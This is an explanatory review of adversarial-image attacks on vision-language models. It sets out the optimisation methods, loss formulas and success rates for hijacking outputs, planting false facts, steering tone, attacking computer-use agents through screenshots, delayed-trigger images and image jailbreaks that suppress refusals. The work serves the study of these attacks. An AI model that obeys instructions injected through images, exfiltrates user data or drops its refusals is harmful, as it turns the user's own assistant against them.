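# Adversarial images against vision-language models: forced outputs, jailbreaks and the extraction of hidden context and model internals

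## How a model reads an image, and what it keeps hidden

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Commercial assistants such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude are vision-language models, and so are open models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, whose weights (the billions of numbers learned in training) anyone can download. People use these models to extract data from forms and charts, describe photographs and, increasingly, operate a computer from screenshots.

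An adversarial image is a picture built or altered to make a model misbehave. Against older vision systems, which only sorted pictures into categories, the usual result was a wrong label. A vision-language model produces free text, which may include a link for the user to click or a command for another program to carry out, so an attacker who controls the picture can also control that link or command. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) coined the term "image hijack" in *Image Hijacks* for a picture that makes the model show a behaviour of the attacker's choosing, whatever the user asks. Cruder attacks write instructions into the picture as legible text.

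What such attacks can do, and whether they can also expose information that a user or company keeps private, depends on what happens to an image between upload and answer and on where that information is held.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which for text are short words or pieces of longer ones. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, and the rest of its computation is arithmetic on vectors. A picture also has to be turned into vectors like these before the model can use it.

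The first step is resizing the image. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, distinguish fixed-resolution systems, which scale every image to one square size, from dynamic-resolution systems, which largely preserve the original scale. Claude uses dynamic resolution, with upper limits on image size. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1075 × 1520 pixels. That is too large for Anthropic's standard tier, so the system shrinks it to 924 × 1307, then pads the bottom and right edges to the next multiple of 28, giving 924 × 1316. Resizing recalculates the pixel values that an attacker has tuned one by one, and Hu and colleagues point out that an attack built for the wrong input size arrives distorted.

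Next, the vision encoder cuts the resized picture into small squares called patches. This method comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which fed patches instead of words to a transformer, the network design behind language models. If a picture is H pixels high and W pixels wide, and each patch is P pixels on a side, the number of patches is N = HW/P². A 224 × 224 pixel picture with 14-pixel patches has 224/14 = 16 patches along each side, or 16 × 16 = 256 in total.

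Each of those patches contains 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 588 numbers in all. The encoder puts these numbers in a row, multiplies them by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, and adds a second learned vector that represents the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (24 in the size that Dosovitskiy and colleagues call "Large"), where an operation called self-attention lets every patch draw on every other. The encoder's output vector for the top-left corner can therefore depend on pixels anywhere in the picture, so an attacker who controls only a banner at the edge of a screenshot can influence the vectors for the rest of it.

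A small component called the projector converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. LLaVA, the open model on which Bailey and colleagues ran most of their attacks, originally used a very simple projector. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) multiplied each encoder vector by a single trainable matrix. They write this as H = W·Z, where Z holds the encoder's features, W is the matrix and H is the resulting sequence of image tokens, each as long as the vector for a word. They trained W on about 595,000 captioned pictures with everything else frozen, and compare this stage to training a visual tokenizer for an unchanged language model.

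The image tokens join the text tokens in one sequence. In LLaVA's training format, the system prompt comes first. It contains the developer's instructions, which the user usually doesn't see. Next comes the user's turn, with the image before or after the question, and then the answer. All the input the model has at that point, including earlier turns, documents and tool results, makes up its context window. The model uses this input to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it and runs the model again.

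Some models merge patches into fewer tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896 × 896 picture into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens. For a picture of the same size, *VTCBench* (2025) gives 784 tokens in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in the older Qwen2.5-VL, both of which merge each two-by-two block of patches into one token. Commercial providers also publish counts, mostly so that customers can predict their bills. Anthropic's *Vision* documentation page counts one token for every block of 28 × 28 pixels. OpenAI counts patches of 32 × 32 pixels and, for GPT-6 Astra, multiplies the total by 1.2 before charging. With multipliers like this, billing units need not match what the encoder does internally.

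### One sequence for instructions and data

Once the image tokens are in the sequence, the language model treats them much as it treats words. According to *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), the task differs from ordinary language modelling in that some tokens are visual and the model generates only text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) states that in Qwen2.5-VL the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes only one structural restriction, a causal mask that stops a token from drawing on later tokens. Each token of the answer can therefore draw on the system prompt, the question and the picture through the same operation.

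These descriptions of architecture include no security argument, but one follows from them. An operating system can mark a region of memory as data and prevent the processor from executing it. A transformer has no equivalent way to stop data from acting as instructions. In LLaVA's training format, for example, Liu and colleagues define the user's first instruction as the question and the picture together. Text markers show where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins, and training can teach a model to give the developer's instructions more weight than words in a photograph. But that weighting is a learned tendency, and an unusual enough input may override it.

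Developers also have a practical reason not to forbid a model from acting on the content of images. A user who photographs a handwritten to-do list and asks for help with it wants an answer based on the items on it.

Some models keep images out of the text sequence. According to *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), 36 of the 48 layers in MOSS-VL's language model operate on text alone, and the other 12 bring in visual information through cross-attention, which lets text tokens draw on image tokens without putting both in one sequence. *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters* (2024) names Flamingo and CogVLM as earlier models that integrate visual information directly into the language model, and treats the shared sequence as the more common choice. Qwen3-VL combines the two approaches by placing visual tokens in the sequence and feeding further visual features directly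 into several layers (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Even when the sequences are separate, as in MOSS-VL, the image still alters the vectors from which the model computes its answer. Bailey and colleagues' experiments, which used LLaVA, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2, do not settle whether models with separate sequences are harder to hijack.

### Why pixels are easier to adjust than words

Text and images reach the shared sequence by different routes, which favours an attacker who uses images. As *LatentLens* (2026) describes, text goes through a tokenizer and then a lookup table with one row per vocabulary entry, while an image goes through the encoder and a projection that can output any vector within its range.

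An attacker who wants the model to write a certain sentence can measure how improbable the model currently makes it, a number called the loss. Every operation between a pixel and the loss can be differentiated, so the attacker can compute the gradient, which shows whether raising each colour value in the picture slightly would make the sentence more or less likely, and by how much. A 224 × 224 picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 such values, and one calculation gives the direction for all of them. The attacker shifts every value a little in the direction that makes the sentence more likely, then repeats. Each colour value is limited to 256 levels, but the levels are ordered and closely spaced, and Bailey and colleagues round to the nearest one at the end.

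For text, the same calculation gives a direction in which to shift each token's vector, but the slightly shifted vector is not in the lookup table. For example, no token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". An attacker who can only type has to replace whole tokens, and can use the gradient at best as a hint about which swaps to try.

Bailey and colleagues compared image and text attacks on LLaVA, using Greedy Coordinate Gradient, then the leading automated text attack, for the text. The text attack made the model output one fixed sentence 13.5% of the time, while a faintly altered picture did so 99% of the time. The gap was much smaller for getting past refusals, at 82% for text and 92% for pictures. The comparison may somewhat overstate the advantage of pictures, because a longer text attack might have done better. The researchers limited the text attack to 32 tokens because,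 they said, LLaVA turns one picture into 32 tokens. But their pixel percentages imply that the pictures were about 224 pixels square, which makes 256 tokens with the encoder's 14-pixel patches.

### What an attacker might be after

Making a model say something is one goal. Finding something out is another, and the word "extraction" covers targets that have little in common.

| Layer | What it holds | Who can normally see it |
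|---|---|---|
| The user's conversation | Questions, answers, uploaded files and pictures, results from tools such as an email search | The user, and the companies that run the application and the model |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The developer's instructions and the list of tools the model may call | The developer and the model's provider; usually not the user |
| Preprocessing and architecture | Resizing rules, patch size, the number and width of layers | Anyone, for open models; for closed ones the provider, plus readers of whatever it publishes |
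| Activations and caches | The intermediate vectors of a single run, and the ones the system stores to avoid computing them twice | Whoever operates the machine |
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Anyone, for open models; the provider, for closed ones |
| Training data | The text and pictures behind the weights | The model's developer, and the public where the developer releases the data |

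The conversation and the system prompt sit in the context window as tokens. Language models often copy tokens from the context into their answers, as when they quote a document or correct a paragraph, so an image that triggers copying is enough to expose either one. Weights, activations and layer counts are part of the machinery that processes those tokens, so the model cannot copy them from the context. A model asked about its patch size can repeat something from its training data or system prompt, or it can guess. An outsider has to infer the true value from the model's behaviour, as Hu and colleagues did when they recovered patch sizes from a regular pattern of counting mistakes. Training data is an intermediate case, because it is not in the context but the weights can retain passages from it.

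Some details of preprocessing are now public, although Hu and colleagues write that providers typically treat it as private. Anthropic's documentation includes code that computes the exact size to which Claude shrinks a picture, and OpenAI lists size limits for each model. Neither company describes the inside of the encoder there, such as how many layers it has or how it merges patches. Open models can be inspected directly. Liu and colleagues, for example, released LLaVA's code, weights and instruction data.

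### Two attackers

In the simpler case, the user attacks the model. They may want a jailbreak, an input that makes the model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, or they may want to learn the system prompt or something about the model's internals. They don't need to extract the conversation, because it is their own. They control the whole image and the accompanying text, and they can see each answer and try again. The image can look like coloured static, because nobody else has to see it.

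The other attacker is a third party who uses an image to attack the user. Bailey and colleagues imagine an assistant that can search a person's email, browse the web and act on that person's behalf, and an attacker who plants an image on a page the assistant will visit. Because the assistant acts by writing commands, an image that controls what it writes also controls what it does. The attack is a prompt injection when the image carries instructions that the model follows as if the user had given them.

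This third-party attacker has a much harder task. They do not know what the user will ask, so the picture has to work for almost any question. It may also have to look ordinary if the attacker needs to trick someone into passing it on. Often the attacker can change only an attack region, such as an advertisement within a screenshot, and may not know where on the screen it will appear. (Bailey and colleagues call this region a patch, but it is unrelated to the encoder's patches.) The answer appears on the user's screen, so an attacker who wants private data also needs the picture to trigger a way of sending it out. In Bailey and colleagues' version, the model writes a command to email the user's text to the attacker. They checked whether the command had the correct form, but the assistant that would have sent the email was hypothetical.

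### White-box and black-box access

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute the gradients needed to optimise an image. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. In the strict form described by Hu and colleagues, the deployed model returns only text, without gradients, logits or activations. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, and mention gray-box assumptions for cases in the middle.

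Open models allow white-box attacks, while closed commercial models give outsiders only black-box access. To attack a closed model, attackers usually build the image on an open surrogate model and then try it on the target. If the image works there too, the attack has transferred, but it may well fail. Bailey and colleagues note that many applications run on open models, and to attack one of these, an attacker needs only to find out which model it uses.

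Access to a model is different from access to a deployment of it. Someone who downloads an open model already has its architecture and weights, so extracting them through an image only makes sense when the attacker has black-box access. The download doesn't include the system prompt a company has written for its own copy, or what that company's customers type into it. White-box access helps an attacker build an image that might expose this information, but the attacker still has to get the image into the running system.

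### Perturbation budget and attack success rate

Nearly every result about altered pictures comes with a perturbation budget, ε, which limits how far the altered picture may depart from the original. Jiang and colleagues give the general condition as ‖x_adv − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where x is the original, x_adv is the altered picture, and p selects the distance measure. Bailey and colleagues and Hu and colleagues set p to infinity, so that only the largest change to any single colour value counts. With ε = 8/255, a value that starts at 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. This budget does not limit how many values change, and an attack usually changes most of them.

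Small differences in ε can determine whether an attack works. When Bailey and colleagues forced LLaVA to output a fixed sentence, the attack worked 99% of the time at ε = 8/255, 94% at 4/255 and never at 2/255. The limit matters most to a third-party attacker, whose image may have to look normal, while a user attacking the model directly can ignore it.

The attack success rate is the share of trials that succeed, but studies define success differently. For the fixed sentence, Bailey and colleagues tested the picture with 1,000 instructions that had not been used to build it and counted only exact matches, so a rate of 99% means about 990 exact copies. For jailbreaks, they used 100 harmful requests and judged by hand whether the model had made a reasonable effort to comply. An unaltered photograph of the Eiffel Tower scored 4% on that test, which is the baseline to subtract from an attack's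 score. Hu and colleagues, in attacks on GPT-4o and Claude, altered 1,000 different pictures and counted how often the model named the object the attacker had chosen. Their 78.5% for a standard attack on GPT-4o is a share of pictures, while Bailey and colleagues' 99% is a share of instructions given with a single picture, so the lower figure could be the more alarming one.

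## Optimising an image to force a chosen output

Several research groups showed in 2023 that a slightly altered picture can make a vision-language model write a sentence of the attacker's choosing. In the simplest version, the attacker picks a picture, a question and the sentence the model should give in reply, then adjusts the pixels until the model gives it. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, write out this problem, which they had first tackled three years earlier. Call the question t, the altered picture x̃ and the chosen sentence ŷ, with tokens ŷ₁ to ŷₘ. The attacker looks for the x̃ that makes this sum as large as possible:

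log p(ŷ₁ | t, x̃) + log p(ŷ₂ | t, ŷ₁, x̃) + … + log p(ŷₘ | t, ŷ₁, …, ŷₘ₋₁, x̃)

Each term is the log-probability that the model assigns to one token of the sentence, given the question, the picture and the preceding tokens. The terms add up to the log-probability of the whole sentence. No pixel value may change by more than ε from its original.

Also in 2023, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues used an image to make the model write an instruction as its first answer. If the application then fed that answer back to the model as part of the conversation, the model followed the instruction. The user could see the instruction on the screen. The 2023 paper gave examples but did not systematically measure how often they worked. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), co-written by two of the same researchers, also describes this method.

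In concurrent work, Bailey and colleagues write that neither of these papers clearly showed a single image working across different user inputs. A third-party attacker needs an image that does, because the user chooses the question.

### Behaviour Matching

Bailey and colleagues' answer is a method called Behaviour Matching, which optimises one picture against many inputs at once.

1. The attacker defines a target behaviour B, a rule that gives the desired output for every user input. To force a fixed sentence, B returns that sentence whatever the input. B can also depend on the input, as in the attack that makes a model copy the user's text into an email command.
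2. The attacker collects a set C of example inputs. Bailey and colleagues took theirs from Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions and answers for training assistants.
3. For each input, the attacker runs the model on the picture, the input and the desired output, and computes a loss called the cross-entropy. For plain text this adds up −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the desired token. A token at 50% adds 0.69, and a token at 1% adds 4.6. The model receives the desired earlier tokens even where it would have written something else (a technique called teacher forcing), so a single run scores the whole sentence.
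4. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss and moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers it. If a value has now strayed more than ε from the original, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted value. Repeating this many times is projected gradient descent. The model's weights stay the same throughout.
5. At the end, the attacker rounds each value to a whole number from 0 to 255, which makes the result an ordinary image file, and tests it on inputs outside C.

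In one line, the attacker solves

x̂ = argmin over x of Σ (ctx ∈ C) L( M(x, ctx, B(ctx)), B(ctx) )

where ctx is a user input, M gives the model's logits for the desired output, and L is the cross-entropy.

Summing the loss over many inputs makes the picture work for questions the attacker has never seen. A picture optimised for one question can lower the loss by exploiting something peculiar to that question, such as its wording or length. With the sum, a pixel change that lowers the loss on one question but raises it on a thousand others increases the total, so the optimiser drops it. The changes it keeps lower the loss on most of the questions, and they tend to do the same for similar new ones. Ordinary machine learning generalises from training examples in the same way and has the same weakness, so the picture may fail on inputs very different from those in C. Bailey and colleagues also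 drew their test instructions from Alpaca, so their results show generalisation only to new questions of a familiar kind.

### Why changes too small to see are enough

A linear example shows how small changes to many pixels can add up. Suppose that the score for some token is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 picture, with each value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let the weights have an average size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε = 8/255 and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change now pushes the score up, by a total of

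150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

If the score is a logit and the other tokens' scores don't change, adding 4.7 multiplies the token's odds by e^4.7, or about 110. A token that had a 1% chance would then have a slightly more than 50% chance.

Random noise of the same strength would do almost nothing. If the signs are random and all the weights are the same size, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.012, which changes the odds by about 1%. A person would find it hard to tell the noisy picture from the attacked one.

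Real models are not linear, and the attacker has to use one set of pixels to raise the probability of many tokens after many different questions. The method therefore needs thousands of small steps, with a fresh gradient at each one. The example also suggests why attacks can fail suddenly as ε shrinks. Halving ε halves the shift in the score, which reduces the factor multiplying the odds to its square root, so the factor falls from 110 at 8/255 to about 11 at 4/255 and 3 at 2/255.

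### The exact-string test

Bailey and colleagues ran this experiment on LLaVA-13B, which combines a vision encoder with Meta's LLaMA-2 13B chat model. The target sentence invited the user to download a guide from a malicious site. They counted an output as a success only if it matched the target exactly, since a web address with one wrong character is useless to the attacker. They optimised each image for at most 12 hours on one data-centre GPU.

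The attack usually worked at ε = 4/255 but never at 2/255. This threshold is probably so sharp in part because the output had to be an exact copy. If a model gets each token right 90% of the time, it gets a whole 15-token sentence right only about 21% of the time.

An attacker who controls only a square of the picture, but can set its pixels to any value, faces a similar threshold. When the square's position was fixed, a square 60 pixels wide (7% of the picture) forced the sentence 95% of the time, but one 40 pixels wide (about 3%) never did. When the square could appear anywhere, the attack succeeded 98% of the time at 160 pixels wide (51% of the picture) and never at 120 pixels (29%). An advertisement in a known position on a page could therefore plausibly carry the attack, but one that moves around the screen would have to fill about half of it.

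The moving squares also looked different. Some contained readable fragments of the target sentence, such as "malware" and "download", along with a downward arrow and what appears to be the Windows logo. Bailey and colleagues think an attack in a fixed region can exploit how the encoder treats particular positions, while a moving one has to rely on features the encoder interprets the same way wherever they appear.

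Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a text attack, forced the same sentence only 13.5% of the time, but it probably had just an eighth as many tokens as the image. The strict scoring also counted against it. Most of its outputs included the target sentence followed by some wrong tokens, so a user would often still have seen the link. The average output was about 12 single-character edits away from an exact match.

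Equal lengths would probably not have closed the gap, though. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 256 freely chosen tokens carry about 3,800 bits of information. An image with ε = 8/255 allows 17 levels for each of its 150,528 values, or about 615,000 bits, and the attacker can use gradients to adjust every value. Images most likely have an advantage, but the difference between 99% and 13.5% is not a good measure of its size.

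### Prompt Matching

An attacker can easily specify a fixed sentence as the target output. It is harder to specify targets that make the model answer as if a false claim were true, because the right output depends on the question. For Bailey and colleagues' example, the claim that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome, writing thousands of consistent answers would take a lot of work, but a prompt can state the claim in one sentence.

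Bagdasaryan's group had tried the obvious shortcut of making the picture's vectors resemble those of that prompt, but could not get them close enough to affect the model, and Bailey and colleagues informally confirmed the failure. They attribute it to the "modality gap", a tendency of image vectors and text vectors to occupy separate areas of the space.

Prompt Matching copies the effect of the prompt instead. For each ordinary instruction in C, the attacker runs the model with the false claim placed in front of the instruction, alongside an ordinary image, and records the logits. These become the target:

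B(ctx) = M(I, p + ctx)

where I is the ordinary image and p is the prompt with the false claim. The attacker then runs Behaviour Matching, so that the altered picture alone produces the logits that the prompt would have produced.

The method needs logits rather than finished answers. A model prompted with the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will still give Washington as the capital of the United States, so the text of that answer is no use for optimising the image. But the prompt slightly shifts the logits for every token, and the optimiser can use these shifts even when the question is unrelated to the prompt. Bailey and colleagues also included 30,000 requests to repeat the previous sentence, for which the prompt changes the answer completely.

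They tested the pictures with 20 new questions whose answers depend on where the tower stands. The success rates, next to those for the exact string, were:

| Largest change to a colour value | Exact string | False fact |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 40% |
| 64/255 | not tested | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 85% |

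The text prompt itself scored 100%. At its best, the picture made the model repeat the claim and also answer related questions as if it were true. When asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber.

However, the test used only 20 questions, so 5% is one question and 85% is 17. It also covered only one false fact and one model. It shows that an image can make a model answer related questions as if a false fact were true, but only with changes much larger than those that force a fixed sentence. A likely reason is that a fixed sentence is the same for every question, while answers consistent with a false fact must still depend on the question.

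### Steering an answer without replacing it

A user who asks about a price chart and gets an unrelated sentence about a download will suspect something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues wanted images that keep the answer relevant but change its slant, for example by making the model describe the same chart optimistically or pessimistically.

Their method differs from Behaviour Matching mainly in the training examples. For each picture, they had ChatGPT write 100 questions about its contents, then answer them with the chosen slant. They used 40% of these question-answer pairs to optimise the picture and kept 60% for testing. The target answers depend on both the question and what the picture shows, so the optimiser cannot succeed by making the model ignore either one. The researchers compare the optimised picture to a soft prompt, a set of tuned vectors that engineers place in front of a model's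 input to change its behaviour. An attacker cannot enter vectors directly into someone else's system, but can submit a picture that the encoder converts into them.

The researchers tried twelve objectives on 15 pictures and three open models, with ε = 32/255. The table gives results for six of the objectives. In each cell, the first figure is the success rate with the altered picture, and the second is the success rate with an unaltered picture and a plain-text request for the same thing.

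| Objective | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in Spanish | 80% / 79% | 21% / 1% | 37% / 1% |
| Positive tone | 44% / 61% | 41% / 68% | 43% / 36% |
| Negative tone | 33% / 16% | 5% / 25% | 18% / 2% |
| Republican slant | 45% / 22% | 18% / 27% | 27% / 13% |
| Investment spam | 51% / 36% | 33% / 9% | 49% / 1% |
| Attacker's link | 22% / 11% | 25% / 9% | 31% / 1% |

ChatGPT also judged the answers, and rated 96% to 98% of them as relevant to the question and the original picture, depending on the model attacked. Pictures made with an earlier jailbreak method scored 0% on the same test. Relevance matters because an off-topic answer is the first sign of the attack that a victim would notice.

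The steering itself was less dependable. On LLaVA, the images hardly affected negative tone and fell well short of text instructions on political slant, although Zhang and colleagues describe the images as comparable to text instructions on all twelve objectives. On InstructBLIP, the image meant to produce a negative tone lowered the rate of negative responses from 26% without an attack to 18%. Other objectives were too easy to be informative, because even without an attack all three models always answered in English and used formal language at least 94% of the time.

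In several cells the picture works far better than the text instruction. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on image descriptions had suppressed some abilities of the underlying language models, such as writing in Spanish, and that the pictures restore them. Their attack could then do things that Prompt Matching can't, since Prompt Matching can only imitate what the model already does in response to text. But the comparison is between a picture optimised on 40 examples and a single untuned sentence, and these models were generally poor at following instructions. A better-worded request might also have worked.

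The budget is also eight times the 4/255 with which Bailey and colleagues forced the fixed sentence most of the time, so a viewer is more likely to notice the changes. When Zhang and colleagues halved the budget to 16/255 on MiniGPT-4, the success rate for positive tone fell from 44% to 26%.

### Attack images in a screenshot

Bailey and colleagues only imagined an assistant that would act on a hijacked answer. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked a working one, the standard agent in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment in which a model operates a Windows computer. The attacker's image reaches the agent through the agent's own screenshots, which capture it as part of the desktop background or in a post on the social media site Bluesky.

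A program called a screen parser first finds the buttons, icons and text in the screenshot, draws numbered boxes around them and lists them. The system then shrinks the marked-up screenshot and gives it to the model with the list, the user's request and notes on earlier steps. The model replies with a few lines of code, and the agent runs them.

An attacker has to get past each of these stages. The parser blocks gradients, so Aichberger and colleagues ran it first and optimised the marked-up screenshot it produced. They placed the attack region where the parser had drawn no boxes and periodically checked that the altered image had not caused new ones. They replaced the shrinking step with a differentiable approximation. The attack region covered about a seventh of the screen, with ε = 25/255. On the desktop, they faded the changes towards the edges, which lowered the average limit to about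 3/255.

The two target outputs were a 33-token program that fills the computer's memory and a 52-token program that opens a pornographic site. As in the exact-string test, an output counted as a success only if it matched the target exactly.

Experiments by Aichberger and colleagues show the effect of the sum over inputs. When they optimised each image for one request and one screenshot, it worked every time on that pair and 31% to 100% of the time with new requests on the same screen. It never worked with the same request on a new screen, even when only the desktop icons or the surrounding posts had changed. They then optimised over all combinations of 12 requests and 12 screenshots. The success rate on new requests and new screens together was 100% when the model always picked its most likely token, and 75% to 90% when it chose more randomly. This took 20,000 to 28,000 optimisation steps,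 up from at most 3,000.

The images also worked after some changes that the optimisation had not included. With a different screen parser, success rates fell to between 40% and 98% under the most predictable setting. In another test, the agent had to open a browser and find the social media site before it encountered the image, so its input contained a record of earlier steps. On unseen screens, the memory attack then worked 67% of the time and the website attack 42%. A single image could also work against three Llama models when all three were included in the optimisation, but a fourth that was left out never produced the target output.

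Bailey and colleagues' experiments left open whether an image can still control a model's output when the model processes image and text as separate sequences. Aichberger and colleagues attacked Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models, which bring in images through cross-attention rather than placing image tokens among the text. This separation evidently does not prevent the attack.

The researchers assumed, in the attacker's favour, that no desktop icon would cover the attack region and that the malicious post would be first in the feed. They also discuss an image that spreads from computer to computer, like a worm, by making agents repost it. They call this a first demonstration, but the two programs they tested do not repost anything, and they leave a systematic study to future work.

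### Images that wait for a topic

An uploaded picture usually stays in the context window for the rest of the conversation, so a hijack could stay inactive while the user talks about other things. Schlarmann and Hein built such an attack, which they call Visual Memory Injection. The user asks where a photograph was taken, gets the right answer, plans a holiday with the model's help and eventually asks which stock to buy. The model then recommends the stock the attacker chose.

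Their 2023 method, which uses one question and one target, is poorly suited to this. When they tried it on Qwen3-VL, it failed almost completely beyond the first turn, and the stock recommendation often leaked into answers about other subjects. The new attack adds a second goal and varies the conversation. It maximises

log p(y_anchor | t_anchor, x̃) + log p(y_target | c⁽ᵏ⁾ + t_target, x̃)

The first term rewards a normal answer to an ordinary opening question, such as a request for a caption. This "benign anchoring" makes the model less likely to give the target answer to every question. The second term rewards the attacker's target answer to the trigger question after a conversation c⁽ᵏ⁾. The optimiser regularly changes the conversation length, from one exchange up to eight turns, then starts over. Like the sum over questions in Behaviour Matching, this keeps the image from depending on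 one conversation history.

Schlarmann and Hein limited perturbations to ε = 8/255 and attacked Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, all open models with about eight billion parameters. They used 40 photographs and four targets: a stock, a phone, a political party and a nonexistent car, the "Apple iCar". An attack counted as successful only if the model named the target after the trigger question and had not mentioned it in any earlier turn. Some images still worked after more than 25 unrelated turns and 10,000 tokens of conversation, and attacks succeeded for every combination of model and target. Rewording the trigger question reduced the success rate only slightly. The newer Qwen3-VL was generally more resistant than Qwen2.5-VL.

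Success on every combination takes only a few working pictures out of 20, so it is a weaker result than it may sound. This matters little to an attacker with a copy of the model, who can test each picture in advance and publish only the ones that work.

The scoring misses some flaws in the concealment. Schlarmann and Hein check that a conversation looks normal by searching the earlier answers for keywords connected with the target. Four people who read a sample of successful conversations judged 95.2% of the unrelated answers to be helpful. But in one of the paper's examples, the user asks Qwen2.5-VL for help with an email inbox, and the answer begins by noting that the picture cannot be used for organising email. In another, the model's holiday advice includes the building from the photograph. A user might find these answers odd, though probably not odd enough to suspect the picture.

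### Aiming at the middle of the model

All the attacks so far target only the model's final output. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CrossMPI, an attack that also targets the vectors the model computes before that output. It aims to change how the model interprets its task by altering only the picture, while the user's text stays the same. To do this, it pushes the intermediate vectors towards those the model would compute if given the attacker's own question and picture.

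A model has many more intermediate vectors than image tokens. For a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, Yang and colleagues put the numbers at about 10⁷ for the intermediate state and 10⁵ for the image vectors. Matching all the intermediate vectors would be slow and would tie the image to that one model, so they looked for the layers that combine the question with the image. They showed the model pictures of animals and trained a small classifier for each layer to identify the animal from that layer's vectors. At some layers, the classifiers still worked when the question was reworded but did poorly when it asked for something different. Yang and colleagues take these layers, 13 to 15 in the MiniGPT-4 model and near its middle, to be the ones that combine the task with the visual evidence.

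This agrees with their attack results, in which optimising for the middle layers worked better than optimising for the early or final ones. Earlier attacks had mostly concentrated on the final layers, but they argue that what the model will do is largely determined by that point, and the final layers are converting it into words. CrossMPI also allows the largest pixel changes at the most important part of the picture and lowers the limit with distance from there.

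Yang and colleagues report a 66.36% success rate in a black-box setting, where they built the images using public models and then submitted them to a target model without using its internals. This is 49.09 percentage points above the average of four earlier attacks (about 17%).

The CrossMPI paper presents its attack as the first image-only attack that changes how a model interprets the user's text, and says that earlier ones affected only what the model saw in the picture. That description does not fit Bailey and colleagues' work, where a fixed sentence already replaced the answer to any question. CrossMPI is more limited in one respect, because it assumes that the attacker knows the user's exact question and the original picture. That could be true of a service that sends every image to a model with the same instruction, such as an automatic captioning tool. It is much less likely in an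 open-ended chat, where an image optimised over thousands of different questions has the advantage.

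## Optimised images that undo trained refusals

An attacker can also use an optimised image as a jailbreak. In one respect this is harder than forcing a fixed sentence, because someone asking for forbidden instructions usually doesn't have them and so can't specify exactly what the model should write.

### Aiming for the first few words

Bailey and colleagues define the ideal target as the answer the model would have given before its safety training. They write this as B(ctx) = M_base(∅, ctx), where M_base is the model without that training and ∅ means no image. Attackers may not have that earlier version, so Bailey and colleagues use a proxy that doesn't require knowing the answer. For each harmful request in the training set, the target is a short opening that agrees to the request and restates it. Behaviour Matching then adjusts the image to make these openings more likely, which makes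 a refusal less likely.

In tests, the model often continued past the opening and answered the request. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, relied on the same tendency. They observed that a model whose reply begins with harmful text keeps producing it without further help from the attacker, but did not explain why.

The likely reason is that a language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including its own words. Models normally refuse at the start of a reply, and when they comply, they normally agree before doing what was asked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model agrees to 4% of harmful requests and backs out 10% of the time after agreeing. An image that always forces the agreeing sentence would then raise compliance from about 4% to 90%, even if it had no direct effect on the rest of the answer.

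An experiment by Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, also suggests that whether the model refuses is determined early in its reply. They sent LLaVA-1.5-7B harmful requests with related pictures, and it answered 84.9% of them. When they altered its internal vectors at the first step of the reply, the rate fell to 12.4%.

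### The founding experiments

Carlini and colleagues tested whether models that are harmless in ordinary use stay harmless when someone searches for the worst possible input. They first tried two automated text attacks, which could change up to 30 tokens to make the model write a toxic phrase. The better attack succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but at most 8% on Vicuna, which did.

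This could mean that safety training had made Vicuna robust, or that the attacks were weak. To find out, the researchers tested the attacks on GPT-2 with problems they had already solved by brute force. The better attack solved 11% of them, and only 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence of robustness.

Images were much easier to optimise. Starting from random noise and taking at most 500 gradient steps, Carlini and colleagues made MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter produce the toxic text in every trial. They counted any answer containing the chosen toxic words as a success, even if the model then apologised. They also gave examples of models answering requests they normally refused, although the advice was poor. The 100% success rate applies to forcing text that safety training discourages, not to making a model carry out harmful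 requests.

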